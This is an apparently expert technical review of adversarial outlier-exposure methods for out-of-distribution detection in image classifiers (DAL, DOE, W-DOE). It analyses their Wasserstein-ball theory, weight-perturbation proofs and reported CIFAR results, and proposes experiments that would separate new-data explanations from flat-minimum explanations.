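A Wasserstein ball extends in every direction, including towards the distribution of the in-distribution data. If the ball is large enough to contain that distribution, the network has to be both confident and uncertain about the same images.

With ten classes and $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is to give the correct class a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. The in-distribution loss is then 0.60 and the outlier loss is 2.76, a total of 3.35. A network that could perfectly separate in-distribution data from outliers would reach 2.30. The training risk is therefore at least 3.35 for any ball this large, no matter how flexible the network is.

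Smaller balls have a milder form of the same problem, because the radius limits only the average distance. If the in-distribution data are at a distance of 20 from the auxiliary outliers, a ball with a radius of 2 contains a distribution in which a tenth of the supposed outliers are ordinary in-distribution images. In their proof, Wang and colleagues use the same kind of mixture to move part of the auxiliary distribution towards the real outliers, but the definition of the ball does not favour that direction over moving towards the in-distribution data.

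### From the theorem to the trained network

The theorem assumes that the search finds the exact worst case and that training finds the weights with the lowest robust loss. DAL takes ten approximate steps in each batch and updates the distance penalty once per batch, so neither assumption is likely to hold exactly.

The search also takes place in a feature space that changes during training. Wang and colleagues note that their theorem applies only in feature space as a result of searching there. How far a fixed radius reaches depends on the scale of the features. If training doubles every feature and halves the weights of the last layer, the network makes the same predictions, but a radius of 10 reaches only half as far relative to the features.

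A test with frozen features avoids this problem. When Wang and colleagues trained only the last layer on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 43.37% with DAL, compared with 50.09% with outlier exposure. The 6.7-point gain is about half of the 13.5 points they report when training the whole network. The result supports the search itself, but also suggests that much of DAL's improvement depends on changes to the features, where the theory is weakest.

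Wang and colleagues also plotted the CIFAR-10 features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data. The in-distribution and auxiliary features overlapped widely before DAL training and less afterwards, and it was harder for the search to make the outliers worse. Successful training should produce both changes, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably, and the plot doesn't show whether the ball reached the test outliers.

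### The effect of the radius

Wang and colleagues trained DAL with five radii and many settings for the penalty weight. The table gives FPR95, averaged over the five usual test sets, for one group of settings on each data set. The maximum penalty weight is 10 for CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.01, and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, with a step size of 0.001.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
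|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.91% | 33.10% | 92.59% |
| 0.1 | 2.98% | 32.25% | 92.84% |
| 1 | 2.56% | 30.40% | 92.97% |
| 10 | 2.58% | 31.70% | 92.39% |
| 100 | 95.48% | 87.47% | 86.53% |

The results follow the trade-off in the theory. On CIFAR-100, detection improves up to a radius of 1, gets slightly worse at 10, and mostly fails at 100. The paper reports only one run for each setting, but average FPR95 varied between 29.68% and 30.46% across five runs of DAL's standard CIFAR-100 settings, so the improvement from 33.10% to 30.40% is probably real. Wang and colleagues suggest that very large shifts push outliers into the region of in-distribution data, which fits the failure at a radius of 100.

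The result for the smallest radius is harder to explain. A radius of 0.01 allows almost no movement, so training should be close to ordinary outlier exposure. But outlier exposure trained for the same 50 epochs had an FPR95 of 37.35%, about 4 points worse. One possible reason is that the outliers moved farther than the radius allowed. The penalty on movement could not rise above 0.5 in these runs, which may have been too low to keep them within it, and the fixed-size steps can overshoot.

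With a radius of 10 on CIFAR-10, raising the step size used to update the penalty on moving outliers from 0.01 to 1 increased FPR95 from 2.58% to 90.97%. At a step size of 1, the penalty can fall by as much as 10 in one batch, which is its whole allowed range. Training may then alternate between outliers that can't move and outliers that move freely. Reducing the radius to 1 kept FPR95 at 2.82% with the same step size.

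### The effect of a longer search

If better detection came from finding the worst case more exactly, a longer search should help. Wang and colleagues varied the number of search steps:

| Search steps | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33% | 36.47% |
| 1 | 2.90% | 34.12% |
| 2 | 2.41% | 33.55% |
| 5 | 2.61% | 33.30% |
| 10 | 2.62% | 30.38% |
| 20 | 2.46% | 31.27% |
| 50 | 2.74% | 32.01% |
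| 100 | 2.86% | 33.07% |
| 200 | 3.00% | 31.73% |

With no search steps, only the tiny random shifts remain, and the CIFAR-100 result is close to the 37.35% for outlier exposure with equally long training. Ten steps improve it by about 6 points, which is good evidence that the search helps. More than ten steps don't help further. The longer searches may find worse outliers that are less useful for training, or they may keep overshooting.

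The search step size has a similar effect. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 35.74% with a step size of 0.01, 29.00% with 0.5, and 95.07% with 100. Wang and colleagues write that even a step size of 100 improves on outlier exposure, which is true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the settings

DAL has more settings to tune than ordinary outlier exposure. The search grid for the CIFAR experiments has 6 maximum penalty weights, 8 step sizes for the penalty weight, 5 radii, 6 step sizes for the shifts and 5 values of $\lambda$. Training all 7,200 combinations for 50 epochs each would take 360,000 epochs per data set.

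Wang and colleagues chose the settings using held-out in-distribution images and held-out auxiliary outliers. This keeps the test outliers out of the selection, but it can't show which radius suits unseen kinds of outlier. Held-out auxiliary outliers come from the same distribution as those used in training, so their Wasserstein distance from it is zero. Apart from sampling error, the bound would then favour a radius of zero. They selected a radius of 10 for both data sets, the second largest in the grid. Any benefit of the larger radius on the held-out outliers must have come from something other than covering new kinds, perhaps from reducing overfitting.

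For ImageNet, the selected radius was 0.1. The networks and their features differ, so the hundredfold difference in radius isn't a useful comparison of the balls' sizes.

### The bound for W-DOE

In the W-DOE paper, Wang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for training on the worst regret within a Wasserstein ball. The distance term again includes only the distance beyond the radius. The bound also contains the lowest possible loss on real outliers, because regret excludes it. If the model class has a network that always predicts an even split, this term is zero, regret equals risk, and the bound has the same form as DAL's.

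Wang and colleagues argue that a larger radius tightens the bound, and that the bound is "much tighter" than the one for ordinary outlier exposure. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because the two bounds have different starting points. W-DOE's is the robust training risk, which can rise as fast as the distance term falls. The sampling error is also larger, by half when $\lambda = 1$.

The training method also departs from the theorem. W-DOE fixes the penalty coefficient, at 4 for CIFAR and 5 for ImageNet, rather than the radius. The radius that matches a given coefficient depends on the network's current weights, so it changes during training. The method also penalizes squared distance, while the theorem defines the ball with ordinary distance. Penalizing squared distance is a reasonable way to discourage long moves, but it produces a different ball from the one in the guarantee.

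### Earlier results for similar searches

The DOE paper, published shortly before DAL, also tested a Wasserstein method on CIFAR-100. The method's FPR95 was 42.85%, compared with 45.68% for ordinary outlier exposure with MSP and 35.95% with MaxLogit. Wang and colleagues attribute the generally weak results of distributionally robust methods to the support limitation, but a Wasserstein ball is not confined to the support.

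A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. If the radius is small and the search uses pixels, the new images may look almost the same as the old ones, even though they are outside the support. The radius may also have been badly chosen, or the search may have stopped too early. DAL's much better results show that a Wasserstein search can work, but they come from a different set of auxiliary outliers, so they don't show which explanation is correct.

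The same comparison includes adversarial training, which, like ATOM, trains on images with small changes that raise the loss. Its FPR95 was 45.24%, almost the same as that of outlier exposure with MSP. If every image moves by at most $\rho$, the average distance is also at most $\rho$, so a Wasserstein ball contains everything that adversarial training can produce with the same limit and distance measure. The ball also lets some outliers move much farther while others stay in place. The Wasserstein method's 2.4-point advantage is in the expected direction but small.

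Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) developed a related search, DivOE, in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*. During training, DivOE extrapolates from the auxiliary outliers, taking several optimisation steps to create new, more informative ones. Like DAL, it can therefore train on outliers that were never in the auxiliary set. But both methods start from that set, and as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for DAL, the region around the auxiliary outliers may not include the real ones.

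## Perturbing the network's weights to create new outliers

DAL changes the features of each outlier directly, while Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure (DOE) temporarily changes the network's weights and keeps the outliers the same. Wang and colleagues argue that a network with slightly different weights responds to a familiar outlier as the original network would respond to an unseen one. Training on that response would then amount to training on new outliers, without a second network to generate them or a hand-made rule for altering images.

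### How a weight change can act as an input change

A network layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and passes the result through ReLU. Suppose the weights change from $W$ to $W(I+\alpha A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $A$ is a matrix that gives the direction of the change, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Matrix products can be grouped in any way, so

$$\big[W(I+\alpha A)\big]\,x = W\,\big[(I+\alpha A)\,x\big]$$

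The left side is the changed layer with the original input, and the right side is the original layer with a changed input. For example, take $\alpha = 1$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The original layer turns $x$ into (1, 5). The changed weights are

$$W(I+A) = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

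and they turn $x$ into (3, 12). The original weights give the same result for the input $(I+A)x = (5, 2)$. Someone who saw only the layer's output could not tell whether the weights had changed or the input had moved from (2, 1) to (5, 2).

DOE perturbs the weights with one matrix per layer, which applies the same transformation to every outlier in the batch. DAL can move each outlier differently, for example one towards "cat" and the next towards "truck". In the W-DOE paper, Wang and colleagues considered a separate weight change for each outlier but rejected it because it would require too much computation.

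### The theorem for whole networks

Both papers extend the identity from one layer to a whole ReLU network. Let layer $l$ have weights $W_l$ and a change $A_l$. The theorem has two conditions:

- Every eigenvalue of every $A_l$ is greater than zero. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged.
- Every $W_l$ is invertible, so the layer has as many outputs as inputs and its input can be worked out from its output before ReLU.

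Changing all the layers is therefore equivalent to transforming the network's original inputs into inputs that follow a different distribution.

The proof works backwards from the last layer. A change $A_2$ in the second layer acts on the output of the first. If ReLU were absent, changing the first layer by

$$\bar A_1 = W_1^{-1} A_2 W_1$$

would have exactly the same effect. This matrix has the same eigenvalues as $A_2$, so they are still positive. The proof combines it with the first layer's own change, and in a deeper network repeats the step until everything has become a change to the original input.

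Wang and colleagues add that for any network and weight change, there is a network with one more layer whose transformed data differ from the originals at least as much. They take this as a reason to expect strong transformations from deep networks. But the result shows only that such a deeper network exists, not that deeper networks usually produce larger changes, because the added layer's change can be chosen to make the proof work.

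### Where the equivalence breaks down

ReLU is the first problem. Consider a network with two inputs whose first layer has the identity matrix as its weights. In the second layer, let

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both weight matrices are invertible, and both eigenvalues of $A_2$ are 1. For the input (1, 0), the changed network's output is $(1+\alpha,\ 1)$, so its first output is larger than its second. In the original network, the second output is always at least as large as the first, because it is the sum of the two hidden values and ReLU makes both of them zero or more. No change to the input can therefore reproduce the effect of changing the weights, however small $\alpha$ is. Changing the first layer too would only alter which input causes the problem.

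The proof misses such cases because it approximates ReLU as linear and then treats all the ReLU units as active. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the W-DOE paper that this step is an approximation, which holds when few outputs are zero. In ReLU networks, however, it is common for many outputs to be zero.

The second problem is that the theorem requires every layer to be square. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values and the classifier has 10 or 100 outputs, so its layers can't all be square.

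DOE also uses a different kind of weight change in practice. It adds a matrix $\alpha P$ to the weights, which matches the theorem only if $P = WA$ for some $A$. This is possible only if every column of $P$ lies in the column space of $W$, the set of outputs that the layer can produce before ReLU. Take a layer with one input and two outputs:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ 0.5\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{or}\quad P = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\ -0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

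Before $P$ is added, the layer's two outputs are equal for every input. Adding the first $P$ to the weights has the same effect as multiplying the input by 1.5. Adding the second $P$ makes the outputs unequal, which no change to the input could do.

If a layer has no more outputs than inputs and its rows are linearly independent, every $P$ has the required form. A classifier's last layer normally meets this condition, so any change to its weights matches some change in the features. The condition fails for layers with more outputs than inputs, such as the first layer of the network in the CIFAR experiments. That layer turns three colour values per pixel into 16 features, so most possible changes to its output do not correspond to any change in the image.

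The W-DOE paper prints the condition as $P = AW$ instead of $P = WA$. With $AW$, the change acts on the layer's output instead of its input, so the identity doesn't apply. This is probably a slip, since the equation that follows uses the correct order.

The search also does not enforce the condition on eigenvalues. It picks $P$ by following a gradient, and the limit on the size of $P$ allows $-P$ whenever it allows $P$. If $P = WA$ and all the eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, then $-P = W(-A)$, and all the eigenvalues of $-A$ are negative.

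### Does the distribution change?

To show that the transformed data follow a new distribution, both papers try to calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new features. Their result, $\log|\det(I+\alpha A)|$, is instead the logarithm of the factor by which the transformation expands volume.

Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution and the transformation doubles it. The papers' expression gives $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The new distribution is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and the true divergence is

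$$\mathrm{KL} = \log 2 + \frac{1}{2 \cdot 2^2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.32$$

The divergence uses both densities at the same point, but the proof mistakenly compares them at different points. At a feature value of 1, the original density is 0.242 and the new one is 0.176. The proof instead compares 0.242 with 0.121, the new density at 2, which is where the value 1 has moved. The ratio computed this way is exactly 2 at every point, so its logarithm is always 0.69.

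| Transformation | Papers' expression | True divergence | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature doubled | 0.69 | 0.32 | +0.69 |
| Feature halved | −0.69 | 0.81 | −0.69 |

The second row makes the error plain, since a divergence can't be negative.

The papers' expression does equal the change in differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the eigenvalues of $A$ are positive, the entropy rises. Two distributions with different entropies can't be the same, so for a single layer the conclusion is right even though the proof is wrong.

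The entropy argument assumes that the features have a smooth density, which ReLU features lack because many are exactly zero, so they need a different argument. If applying $I+\alpha A$ once left the distribution unchanged, applying it any number of times would too. But every eigenvalue of $I+\alpha A$ is above 1, so applying it repeatedly makes every nonzero feature vector grow without bound. The distribution must therefore change unless the features are always zero.

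A positive divergence implies a positive Wasserstein distance, because the Wasserstein distance is zero only when two distributions are identical. Wang and colleagues worry in the W-DOE paper that this implication may not hold, but it does, so it leaves no gap between this theorem and their training method. For the doubled feature, the distance is about 0.80. Its size in a real network is still unknown.

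A change of distribution is also a weak requirement. Setting $A = I$ in the first layer and $\alpha = 1$ doubles every pixel value, so if the auxiliary outliers are photographs of fabric, the result is brighter fabric. This satisfies the eigenvalue condition and produces a new distribution, but it brings the training data no closer to house numbers. The theorem doesn't show that any new inputs resemble the outliers a detector will encounter, so the case for DOE depends on its search and its results.

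### DOE's training loop

DOE looks for the weight change that gives the worst OOD regret. On CIFAR it starts from a trained classifier and trains it for ten more epochs. The first five are a warm-up with ordinary outlier exposure. After that, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 in-distribution images and 256 auxiliary outliers, and pick the strength $\alpha$ at random from 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.
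2. Start with $P = 0$ and estimate the regret on the outliers.
3. Set $P$ to the gradient of this estimate with respect to $P$, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises the estimate fastest.
4. Normalize $P$ so that it meets the size limit $\lVert P\rVert \le 1$.
5. Update a running average of these directions, with $\beta = 0.6$ on CIFAR:

$$P_{\text{avg}} \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,P_{\text{avg}} + \beta P$$

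6. Compute the outlier loss with the weights $W + \alpha P_{\text{avg}}$ and the in-distribution loss with the unchanged weights $W$.
7. Update $W$ to reduce the sum of the two losses, then discard the temporary change.

A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the worst direction, so the method uses a running average. The average also shrinks the weight change when batches give different directions. For example, if the average and the new direction both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the new average has length $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.72$.

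Wang and colleagues varied several of these settings on CIFAR-100, reporting one result for each. FPR95 was 35.3% when all ten epochs were warm-up and the weights were never perturbed, 29.0% with two epochs of perturbed training, and 25.5% with five. Repeating steps 2 and 3 up to ten times made little difference, with FPR95 staying between 24.5% and 26.8% and showing no clear trend. (As printed, each repeat replaces $P$ with a new gradient instead of adding to it, so the repeats are not ordinary gradient ascent.) DOE therefore doesn't seem to need a better solution to the inner problem, and DAL's longer searches had a similar result.

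The strength matters more.

| Strength $\alpha$ | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.20% | 86.49% |
| 0.01 | 27.29% | 94.04% |
| 0.001 | 31.75% | 93.71% |
| 0.0001 | 32.72% | 93.63% |
| Random choice of all four | 25.20% | 94.33% |

Wang and colleagues say random strengths work better because they cover a wider range of outliers. The table only partly supports this, since a fixed strength of 0.01 does nearly as well as the random choice, and several smaller mixtures of strengths do worse than 0.01 alone. A strength of 0.0001 also seems to help, which is surprising because such a small change in the weights should barely transform the outliers.

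### Estimating regret with a multiplier

DOE replaces the exact regret with an estimate that takes one gradient calculation. It multiplies all the logits by a number $t$ and measures how quickly the outlier loss changes as $t$ moves away from 1:

$$G = \left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{OE}}(t f(x))\big]\Big|_{t=1}\right)^2$$

The reasoning is that if simply rescaling the outputs would lower the loss a lot, the network must be far from its best. The idea comes from invariant risk minimization, a method for learning predictors that work in several environments, and from Agarwal and Zhang's work on regret.

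For one outlier with logits $f_k$ and predicted probabilities $p_k$, the derivative is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big) f_k$$

The derivative is the average of the logits weighted by the predicted probabilities, minus their plain average. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The weighted average is 1.762 and the plain average is 1, so the derivative is 0.762 and the estimate, which is its square, is 0.58. With logits of 4 and 0, the weighted average is 3.928 and the plain average is 2, so the derivative is 1.928 and the estimate is 3.72.

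The exact regret in the table below is the outlier loss minus $\log 2$.

| Logits | Larger probability | Outlier loss | Exact regret | Estimate $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 2.02 | 1.33 | 3.72 |
| (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 15.98 |

The estimate ranks the four outliers correctly, and it is zero only when all the logits are equal, as it should be. But for large gaps between the logits, the estimate grows with the square of the gap, while the exact regret grows in proportion to the gap.

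The estimate also amounts to another measure of confidence on outliers. Setting $t$ to zero would make every prediction an even split, so the derivative measures how much the network could gain by becoming less confident about everything. It doesn't compare the network with others that handle the same outliers better, so it has little to do with which outliers the network can fit.

Squaring the derivative doesn't change the direction of DOE's search when the search takes only one step. The derivative is never negative, so squaring it only multiplies its gradient by a positive number, which normalization removes. With two classes and a single outlier, a search based on loss also moves in the same direction, because both searches widen the gap between the logits. The two can differ when they weigh several outliers against each other or choose among more than two classes. These differences are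 the most likely source of any real advantage that DOE's regret-based search has over its risk-based version.

### W-DOE's penalty on feature movement

In the W-DOE paper, Wang and colleagues point out that DOE's training is relatively unstable because its worst-case search has no constraint. DOE does limit the size of the weight change, but not its effect. A small change can move an outlier's features a long way, especially after many layers.

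W-DOE therefore adds a cost for moving the features. Write $\phi(x; w)$ for the outputs of the second-to-last layer with weights $w$. The search looks for a weight change $p$ that makes the following large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[\,G(x; w+\alpha p) \;-\; \gamma\, \big\lVert \phi(x; w) - \phi(x; w+\alpha p)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $G(x; \cdot)$ is the regret estimate for a single outlier, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ideally, the penalty would apply to the distance between the original and transformed images. Wang and colleagues use features instead because the transformed image is hard to compute and, as the ReLU example shows, may not exist.

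Estimating regret separately for each outlier gives more influence to the most confident mistakes. For a batch of two outliers with logits (2, 0) and (4, 0), DOE averages the derivatives and then squares the result, giving 1.81, while W-DOE squares each derivative and then averages, giving 2.15. The second outlier's derivative is about 2.5 times the first's, so W-DOE gives it about 2.5 times the weight in choosing the perturbation direction.

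The penalty also requires a change to the algorithm. At $p = 0$ the features have not moved, so a small step changes the squared distance by almost nothing and the penalty's gradient is zero. A search that restarted from zero at every training step, like DOE's, would never notice the penalty. W-DOE instead starts each search from its running average, takes the gradient $g$ there, and updates

$$p \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,p + \beta g$$

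This formula has a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. The running average settles where $p = g$, whereas gradient ascent would stop where $g = 0$. Suppose $p$ is a single number, the regret estimate rises at a rate of 3, and the penalty reduces this rate by $p$, so that $g = 3 - p$. The penalized objective is highest at $p = 3$. With $\beta = 0.6$, however, the running average goes from 0 to 1.8, 1.44 and 1.51, and settles at 1.5. Gradient ascent would also stop at 1.5 if a further penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p\rVert^2$ were subtracted from the objective. W-DOE no longer normalizes its weight changes, so this implicit penalty may help to keep them small.

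Training on CIFAR lasts 15 epochs, including 10 of warm-up, and uses the same four strengths as DOE. For ImageNet, the paper gives 6 epochs of training and a warm-up of 6. If both figures are in epochs, training would end before the search began, so either one of them is a misprint or the warm-up is in training steps.

Wang and colleagues use their learning bound to explain the improvement. They view DOE as W-DOE with a very large radius, and argue that the penalty shrinks the Wasserstein ball and so avoids the high training risk of one that is too large. This explanation is plausible, although the standard deviation of FPR95 over five runs on CIFAR-100 fell only from 0.98 to 0.94 percentage points. It also depends on the weight changes producing something like the distributions in a Wasserstein ball. A simpler explanation is that the penalty stops the search from damaging the network's features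 so badly that the network can no longer learn anything useful from the outlier loss.

### The flat-minimum explanation

Training with temporary weight changes could help even if it created no new outliers. It is already a popular technique in ordinary classification, under the name of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) describes it, SAM minimises the largest loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

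$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \approx \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert}$$

The aim is to find a flat minimum, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. Suppose that moving a weight by a distance $d$ from its best value adds $50d^2$ to the loss at a sharp minimum and $0.5d^2$ at a flat one. If new data shift the best value by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 at the sharp minimum and by only 0.005 at the flat one. The argument for detection is that the best weights for unseen outliers differ somewhat from the best weights for the auxiliary outliers, and that this difference raises the loss less at a flat minimum.

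The risk-based version of DOE changes the weights along the normalized gradient of the outlier loss, then trains on that loss at the changed weights. Apart from the running average and the random strengths, this is SAM applied to the outlier loss alone. The default version uses the regret estimate instead of the loss to search for the weight change. Wang and colleagues' published code includes a file called "utils_awp", and AWP usually stands for adversarial weight perturbation, a similar technique from adversarial training. They also take their formal definition of a weight change from a paper on flatness by Petzka and colleagues.

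Wang and colleagues use this explanation themselves when W-DOE outperforms outlier exposure on auxiliary data that contain in-distribution images. They attribute the advantage to training with parameter noise, which they describe as a general way to make networks more robust, and they cite the SAM paper.

The two explanations overlap because changing $W$ to $W(I+\alpha A)$ has the same effect as changing the layer's input from $x$ to $(I+\alpha A)x$, so flatness in those weight directions is the same as robustness to those changes in the features. Unlike the flatness explanation, the data explanation requires the transformed outliers to be usefully different from the originals. It also doesn't predict a benefit from weight changes that match no change of input, whereas the flatness explanation does.

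DOE's results fit both explanations. Random weight changes also improve on outlier exposure, but they transform features and favour flat minima at the same time. The failure at a strength of 0.1 could mean that the transformed outliers were too strange to learn from. It also resembles a known limit of SAM. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* notes that a larger $\rho$ finds flatter regions only until the first-order approximation behind the search becomes inaccurate.

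Flatness explains the benefit at a strength of 0.0001 no better than new data does, since the change is tiny under either explanation. The benefit may be partly due to chance.

Another of DOE's tests changed only part of the network, which Wang and colleagues divided into three blocks.

| Blocks changed | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35.76% | 93.82% |
| Second | 32.88% | 93.73% |
| Third | 32.50% | 93.54% |
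| First and second | 27.29% | 94.06% |
| Second and third | 31.89% | 93.63% |
| First and third | 28.07% | 94.04% |
| All | 25.25% | 94.47% |

They argue that changing more layers allows more complex transformations. But a flat minimum also involves all the weights, so the advantage of changing every layer doesn't favour either explanation. The first block is closest to the image, so changing its weights is most plausibly equivalent to changing the input. Changing it alone gave about the same FPR95 as ordinary outlier exposure with MaxLogit, at 35.95%, though AUROC was 1.4 points higher. Adding it to another block helped considerably. This pattern doesn't fit neatly with either explanation.

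### Flat minima in outlier detection

In 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues proposed a method similar to DOE's in *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*. They fine-tune a trained classifier for only 50 steps, using outliers made by shuffling the patches of in-distribution images or swapping their colour channels. As in DOE, the worst-case weight change applies to the outlier loss and not to the classification loss. They present this weight change as a way to find a smoother loss surface and don't claim that it creates new data.

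On ImageNet with the energy score, the method had these effects:

| Test outliers | FPR95, original network | FPR95, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 64.91% | 34.59% |
| SUN | 65.33% | 52.98% |
| Places | 73.02% | 63.70% |
| Textures | 80.87% | 30.80% |

The gains are large but uneven, from 9 percentage points on Places to 50 on Textures. They combine the effect of the method with that of training on shuffled images, which the original network never trained on. Zhang and colleagues also measured sharpness, which was 2.0591 after fine-tuning with their method and 2.1255 after fine-tuning with ordinary gradient descent. The difference of about 3% is in the expected direction but small, and a correlation between flatness and detection would not show that one causes the other.

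Their method changes only the parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale and shift each feature. These changes transform the data in much simpler ways than DOE's theorem describes. If they are enough to improve detection, complex transformations may be unnecessary.

*Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shinohara and Aizawa, 2026) gives evidence that flatness is not a complete explanation. It compares three ways to finish training a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-100: ordinary fine-tuning; trainable weight averaging, which learns the best combination of the network's weights from different points in training; and trainable weight averaging with a correction that separately adjusts the strongest component of the last layer's weights. In plots of the loss surface, both averaging methods reached flatter regions than fine-tuning, and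 these regions were about equally flat.

The table gives FPR95 with MSP. The plots are of networks trained without outlier exposure.

| Method | No outliers: SVHN | Textures | Places | Outlier exposure: SVHN | Textures | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 84.2% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 80.2% | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| Averaging | 80.1% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 77.3% | 86.9% | 85.1% |
| Averaging with correction | 79.0% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 70.3% | 82.4% | 78.6% |

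Plain averaging made the network flatter but worsened its detection of textures, with and without outlier exposure. The corrected version was about as flat and did better on all three test sets, so something other than flatness must explain the difference. The evidence is limited because the plots show only a small slice of the loss surface, and plain averaging also lowered accuracy on the known classes. More importantly, the plots concern a network that had never trained on outliers, while DOE would flatten the outlier loss. A flat classification loss might do little for detection even if a flat outlier loss helps a lot.

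*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses flatness as a signal for detecting outliers and compares it with scores such as MSP. That comparison does not test whether training for flatness explains DOE's gains.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The column-space condition suggests a direct test. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, any weight change $P$ splits into two parts:

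$$P = \underbrace{W W^{\dagger} P}_{\text{matches an input change}} + \underbrace{(I - W W^{\dagger})\,P}_{\text{matches none}}$$

Here $W^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that aren't square. For the layer with one input and two equal weights, a change of (0.6, 0.2) splits into (0.4, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.2). The first part has the same effect as a larger input, while the second makes the outputs unequal, which no input can do.

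An experimenter could train one group of networks with only the first part of the perturbation and another with only the second, adjusting the strengths so that both raise the outlier loss equally. If DOE's gains come from new data, the first group should keep most of them and the second should lose them. If the gains come from flatness, both groups should improve. The split is easiest to make in a network without convolutions. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to many overlapping patches of an image, and the separate changes to those patches may give different values to the pixels they share.

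A second test would use DOE's own network. For each outlier and weight change, the experimenter would search for an image whose features in the unchanged network nearly match the original outlier's features in the changed one. The experimenter would then use these images for ordinary outlier exposure, without DOE's weight changes. If this reproduced the gains, new data would be enough to explain them. If the search found no such images, the weight changes would not be equivalent to changing the images, and the data explanation could apply only to features.

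Both tests need a careful measure of flatness, because a network's weights can look sharper even when the network computes the same thing. For example, a network with one hidden unit might multiply its input by $a$, apply ReLU, and multiply by $b$. The settings $a = b = 1$ and $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ give identical predictions, but adding 0.1 to $b$ raises the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports SAM sharpness, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness side by side. For DOE, the experimenter should apply such measures to both the outlier loss and the classification loss. All the networks should then be compared on each kind of unseen outlier, using the same score and several random seeds.

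## When a searched outlier is no longer an outlier

A searched outlier is valid if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes. This depends on what the input shows, not on where the search began or what the network predicts. A photograph of cloth is still a valid outlier and a useful training example even if the classifier confidently labels it a cat. But if a search starts from a photograph of a dog and ends at an image that shows a cat, the result is invalid, and training on it makes the network less confident when it classifies cats.

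A search for outliers with high loss tends to find invalid ones, because the loss is high where the network is confident, and a trained classifier is most reliably confident about its own classes. The problem gets worse as training succeeds. If a detector already gives an even prediction on every true outlier, only in-distribution inputs have a loss above $\log K$, so an unrestricted search can raise the loss only by finding them.

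### DOE's assumption

In the DOE paper, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume their perturbed outliers are valid. They consider this reasonable because the worst OOD regret contains no term that pulls the searched data towards in-distribution data in meaning or style. But rising confidence is enough to pull the data in that direction without such a term.

A better defence is that DOE never changes the image. The network still receives a photograph of a dog, and its prediction should remain uncertain even when its weights are slightly different. The perturbed outlier can be invalid only indirectly, if the perturbed network responds to the dog as the unperturbed network would to a real cat. Validity matters a great deal if DOE works by creating new data, as Wang and colleagues argue, but hardly matters if DOE works by finding flat minima, because it then creates no new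 outliers.

Validity matters more directly for DAL because DAL passes shifted outlier features through the same last layer as the features of in-distribution images.

### A texture and a dog

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats but not dogs, and one of its features measures how cat-like an image is. The classifier predicts "cat" more confidently as this value rises. Cat images have values spread evenly from 3 to 5. The search raises every outlier's value by 1.

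| Outliers | Values before | Values after | Share in the cats' range, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Dogs | 2 to 4 | 3 to 5 | 50% | 100% |

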